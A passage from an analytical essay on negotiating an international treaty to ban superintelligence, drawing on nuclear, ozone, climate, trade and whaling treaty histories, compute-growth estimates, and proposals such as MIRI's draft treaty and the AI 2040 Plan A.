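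The promise has had political effects. Frustration with the nuclear powers led other governments to write a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four fifths since the 1980s, mainly because the Cold War ended. Article VI did not prevent the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals from expiring in February 2026.

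This record is discouraging for an AI treaty. Non-nuclear states accepted limits in 1968 partly in exchange for a promise of later negotiations, and almost sixty years on they have a favourable legal opinion but no way to enforce it. An AI treaty could improve on Article VI by setting deadlines and giving a court jurisdiction. But neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, and both would probably refuse to accept a court's jurisdiction here. It would be more practical to make something the reluctant states want, such as access to shared benefits, depend on finishing the negotiations.

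### Growth from weak beginnings

Supporters also argue that institutions and norms can start weak and become strong. Trade is their best example. Under GATT, which 23 countries signed in 1947, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT as the main trade body in 1995, rulings and retaliation went ahead unless every member, including the country that won, agreed to stop them.

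Between 1974 and 1994, the United States retaliated or publicly threatened to in half of the cases it took to GATT, and Downs and colleagues cite research crediting this pressure with helping to produce the stronger system. Other countries accepted binding rulings partly to restrain the United States. Progress can also be reversed. From December 2019, the WTO's appeals body could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing country could once again stop a ruling by appealing it.

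The ozone convention also grew quickly from a weak text, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections, and the UN Forum on Forests still cannot bind anyone. People more readily remember the weak beginnings that led to stronger rules, so a list of successes does not show how often that happens. Where the rules did grow stronger, powerful members wanted them to and could press others to accept them. An AI convention with a conference and a secretariat would usefully give such members a place to press for stronger rules, but it would not create members who want them. At present neither the American nor the Chinese government is demanding a ban on superintelligence.

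### Starting with a few committed states

Another way to avoid a shallow treaty is to begin with fewer members. When many countries negotiate by consensus, each can demand softer versions of the rules it dislikes. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have smaller effects, though they call the pattern only suggestive. European integration began with six countries in the 1950s and deepened as it expanded, and its court could overrule member governments.

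Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group can adopt stricter rules because it can leave out states that would often break them. They write that they "do not know" whether governments have to choose between a deep agreement and a broad one. The political scientist Michael Gilligan, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argued in 2004 that the choice arises mainly when every member must follow the same rule. If a treaty can set different requirements for each country, reluctant states can join on easier terms without weakening the rules for the rest.

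Starting with a small group of countries works for tariffs or emissions, where a partial effort still helps. It would also work for parts of an AI treaty, such as contributions to research or to the cost of inspections, but not for the ban itself, because any country still allowed to build superintelligence could endanger all the others. The small group would therefore have to include the leading developers from the start. The United States and China could agree on a strict rule and then use their control of chips and markets to bring in other states, which is roughly how the superpowers handled the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A group of committed countries without those two could write stricter rules than a UN conference would, but the rules would mostly bind countries that were not building superintelligence anyway.

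## Whether a treaty made in stages can keep pace with AI

Even a small group of willing states needs time to agree on rules and bring them into force, and AI companies will keep building more capable systems in the meantime. The table shows how long this took for the main treaties discussed so far and for the Convention on Biological Diversity, which countries signed at the 1992 Rio summit to protect species and ecosystems. The convention's Cartagena Protocol covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, and its Nagoya Protocol covers how countries share profits from genetic resources such as medicinal plants.

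| Treaty | First mandate or proposal | First text signed | First specific duties agreed | Those duties in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | July 1968 | Ban in the first text; model inspection agreement, April 1971 | Ban, March 1970; first inspection agreement, February 1972 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | American proposal, 1967 | May 1972 | In the first text | October 1972 |
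| Biological Weapons Convention | British proposal, 1968 | April 1972 | Ban in the first text; inspections never agreed | Ban, March 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | January 1993 | In the first text | April 1997 |
| Ozone convention | UNEP mandate, May 1981 | March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | January 1989; first limit, July 1989 |
| Biodiversity convention | UNEP mandate, June 1987 | June 1992 | Cartagena Protocol, January 2000; Nagoya Protocol, October 2010 | September 2003; October 2014 |
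| Climate convention | UN mandate, December 1990 | June 1992 (adopted in May) | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | February 2005; targets from 2008 |
| Nuclear test ban | Negotiating mandate, January 1994 | September 1996 | In the first text | Not in force |
| Pandemic agreement | Leaders' call, March 2021 | Adopted May 2025, not yet open for signature | Annex due May 2027 | Not in force |

Settling the details before signing did not clearly save time. The chemical weapons negotiators settled them first, and their treaty entered into force 17 years after their working group started. The ozone negotiators postponed the limits, and the first one applied about eight years after they received their mandate. The subjects differ too much for this to prove that working in stages is faster, but these cases give little reason to think it is slower.

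Much of the delay came after governments had agreed. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused to ratify, the others had to wait for Russia, which did so in late 2004.

### How far AI could move in the meantime

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to an estimate of 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in the 30 months that ozone negotiators needed to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. It would grow about 170-fold in the 67 months that climate negotiators needed to get from adopting their convention to adopting the Kyoto Protocol. By contrast, production of the two most common CFCs grew by less than 10 per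 cent a year while diplomats were negotiating the Montreal Protocol.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Over the nearly 13 years between the climate convention's adoption and Kyoto's entry into force, the same formula gives about 130,000-fold growth, which no industry is likely to achieve. Growth has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant.

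AI also does not become more capable in proportion to the number of chips. But developers keep learning to do more with each chip. If the compute needed for a given ability also fell to a third each year, as in the estimate MIRI's researchers cite, the chips sold in one quarter could do about 160 times as much useful training as those sold in a quarter 30 months earlier.

### Why people draw opposite conclusions

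If talks on AI began in January 2027 and went at the pace of the ozone treaties, the first limit would apply in March 2035. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expects AI systems to have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. This is a median estimate, so he thinks it could easily happen earlier or later. Supporters of a treaty conclude from such figures that governments must start at once. Others conclude that treaties are too slow for AI and governments should rely on national laws, export controls or informal agreements.

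Both conclusions can be right, depending on when the danger arrives. Suppose a treaty takes six years, and governments can start either now or in three years. If the danger arrives in four years, the treaty will be too late either way, and governments will need something else. If it arrives in twelve, either start is early enough. Starting now makes the difference only if the danger arrives in six to nine years. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and talks take few resources, so governments have good reason to start early, but not to rely on a treaty alone.

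Kokotajlo has moved towards favouring more domestic regulation before an international deal. The AI Futures Project's scenario has almost no serious regulation until the United States and China make a deal, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret this. Americans want rules on AI whatever China does, and China may be more likely to agree to limits that the United States has already adopted. Chinese developers also build heavily on American progress, so Kokotajlo expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. National law can therefore provide some time to negotiate a treaty but probably can't replace one.

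Treaties can sometimes be made quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires members to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it was in force by the end of October. They could move so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention also required little of its members, who did not have to close any reactors. An AI treaty on reporting serious incidents might be adopted as quickly after a disaster, especially if officials had a draft ready, but a ban on superintelligence would require far more of its members.

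### Ways to shorten the delay

The simplest way to keep later stages on schedule is to put a deadline in the first treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol, members had to begin considering their next targets at least seven years before the first ones expired at the end of 2012. They began on time, in 2005, but did not adopt new targets until December 2012. Those targets covered 2013 to 2020 and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period. A deadline for starting talks therefore does not ensure that governments will ratify the result. A deadline would work better if missing it had a consequence, such as a strict compute threshold that applied until members agreed on another.

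A treaty can let its members change the rules by majority vote, without waiting for ratifications, as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals already on its list. A precedent closer to an AI ban is the International Whaling Commission's 1982 vote, by 25 to 7, to set all commercial whaling quotas at zero from the 1985–86 season. But the whaling convention lets a country exempt itself by objecting. Norway did so and still hunts whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019. The moratorium still saved a great many whales, but an AI ban would achieve much less if two of its most capable members opted out.

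States can also apply a treaty provisionally, which means following it before it enters into force. Eight countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way in January 1948, less than three months after negotiators finished it, and it governed much of world trade for 47 years without ever entering into force. To make this acceptable, negotiators let each country keep existing laws that conflicted with many of the rules, and let it withdraw on 60 days' notice. An AI treaty with similar terms could start quickly, but a government could leave it in less time than a large training run takes. An American president would still need Congress to pass a law.

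A treaty could also let a technical body update its rules. Under the UN drug conventions, experts at the World Health Organization assess new drugs, and a commission of 53 states votes on whether to control them. Its decisions bind all treaty members without ratification. But the commission did not control the stimulant mephedrone until 2015, five years after Britain had banned it, and by then chemists were selling many substitutes. AI inspectors would have a similar problem with new training methods. Under the list of approved techniques proposed by Scher and colleagues, a new method is forbidden in larger training runs until the technical body has assessed it. This would keep the rules from falling behind, but developers would have to wait for permission to use harmless improvements.

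Finally, as few as two states can start without the rest. In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish the treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and it was in force by October. They had already spent years negotiating a complete ban, and succeeded only after leaving out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France and China did not join and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

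Negotiations between just two states can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it took three more years to enter into force. Scher and colleagues expect that an AI deal between the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. Two countries could usefully start the process, but they would have to bring in the others quickly.

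### Two plans for a staged agreement

Scher and colleagues describe one possible sequence in an appendix to their draft treaty. They call it hypothetical and do not recommend it.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governments begin tracking chips and researching verification. |
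| 2 | The two governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year, and notify each other before large training runs. |
| 3 | They lead negotiations on the limits and test methods of checking how chips are used. |
| 4 | States put the full agreement into effect. |
| 5 | Researchers and governments use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. |
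| 6 | The world develops superintelligence safely. |

The early stages look fairly realistic. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, which is part of the second stage. IFP recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare verification measures, which would help with the third stage.

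But the first three stages don't limit what a company may train, and the plan sets no dates. Two governments could make declarations, exchange reports and test equipment for years while the systems they were worried about kept improving. In the fourth stage, members would have only 120 days to find every group of chips above the treaty's limit and move it to a monitored site. They could hardly do this unless they had started looking well before the treaty took effect, so the preparation in the first two stages is important.

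The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* puts the steps in a different order. In its scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing power and the whole world stops training new models before governments begin long negotiations over the permanent rules.

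Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the later steps. Inspectors locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and the two countries move them to data centres that both can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models up to a capability limit, which the two countries raise together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and use these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

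The plan's best feature is that it stops training before the limits are negotiated. Under a framework convention, companies keep training while diplomats argue about limits. If training has already stopped, the diplomats can take longer without the rules going out of date, and companies that want to resume have a reason to press for an agreement. The drawback is that governments would have to accept the most painful step first, when the equipment for checking each other's data centres would still be a year or two from ready. The scenario puts the chance of something like the plan happening at between 5 and 20 per cent.

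Some supporters of Plan A think a weaker start could still work. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, argues that worse versions of it "can bootstrap into better ones" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, 2026). Kokotajlo imagines that the work would continue after leaders sign a treaty, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War despite their mutual distrust.

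The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling later disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout and bargain until Xi gives in. The essay questions whether either country would put its economy at the other's mercy on such terms. One of the scenario's writers replied that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. The reply is reasonable as a comparison with having no deal, but it does not address whether governments would sign. Members of a treaty need to know how they will decide the rules it leaves for later, especially if it leaves many.

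A breakdown could also leave the world worse off than before. In Plan A, governments restrict research on better algorithms but let companies keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, so a race to superintelligence would go much faster if the deal then collapsed. The scenario's answer is to build each country's new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each side would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this, and a plan that let computing power grow more slowly would rely less on such an arrangement.

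### The risk of locking in early rules

Negotiators who work quickly may make bad choices that a treaty's members are later unable to change. The 1992 climate convention lists the industrialised countries that have extra duties. Its members were supposed to review the list by the end of 1998, but they can add a country only with its consent. China and South Korea have never joined the list, although both have become far richer, and the division between listed and unlisted countries held up climate negotiations for two decades.

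Supporters of a strict AI treaty may welcome rules that are hard to reverse. When the International Whaling Commission set its quotas to zero, members promised to review the decision by 1990. Setting new quotas takes a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries have never had, so the supposedly temporary measure has lasted forty years. Conservationists are pleased, and people who fear superintelligence would welcome an AI ban that lasted as long. The same history gives people who think the danger is exaggerated a good reason to reject even a temporary ban.

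Arms-control agreements are at least as likely to collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that START and its successor lasted a few decades, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Plan A says that even a well-run complete halt might fall apart within about a decade, so it proposes using the time to make progress on safety.

The voting rule affects attempts to tighten the limits as much as attempts to loosen them. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China can amend the treaty very quickly by themselves, without ratification by the other members, but each can veto a change. Scher and colleagues present this veto as protection against pressure to relax the limits. However, a fixed compute threshold becomes laxer as training gets more efficient, so a country that wanted looser limits could veto every attempt to lower the threshold and wait. The draft's regular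 reviews would not prevent this, because the same two countries would still have to agree on any change. The reviews are also three years apart, and at the present rate the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would grow sixteenfold in that time.

Negotiators could reduce this problem by writing the changes into the treaty from the start. The treaty could lower the threshold by two thirds each year unless members agreed to keep it where it was, much as the Montreal Protocol's first text contained dated cuts. A veto would then preserve the stricter rule. If research slowed, the treaty would begin to forbid harmless systems, and members would have to agree to stop the reductions. They could probably correct that mistake in time, but they might not be able to do so if the threshold stayed too high.
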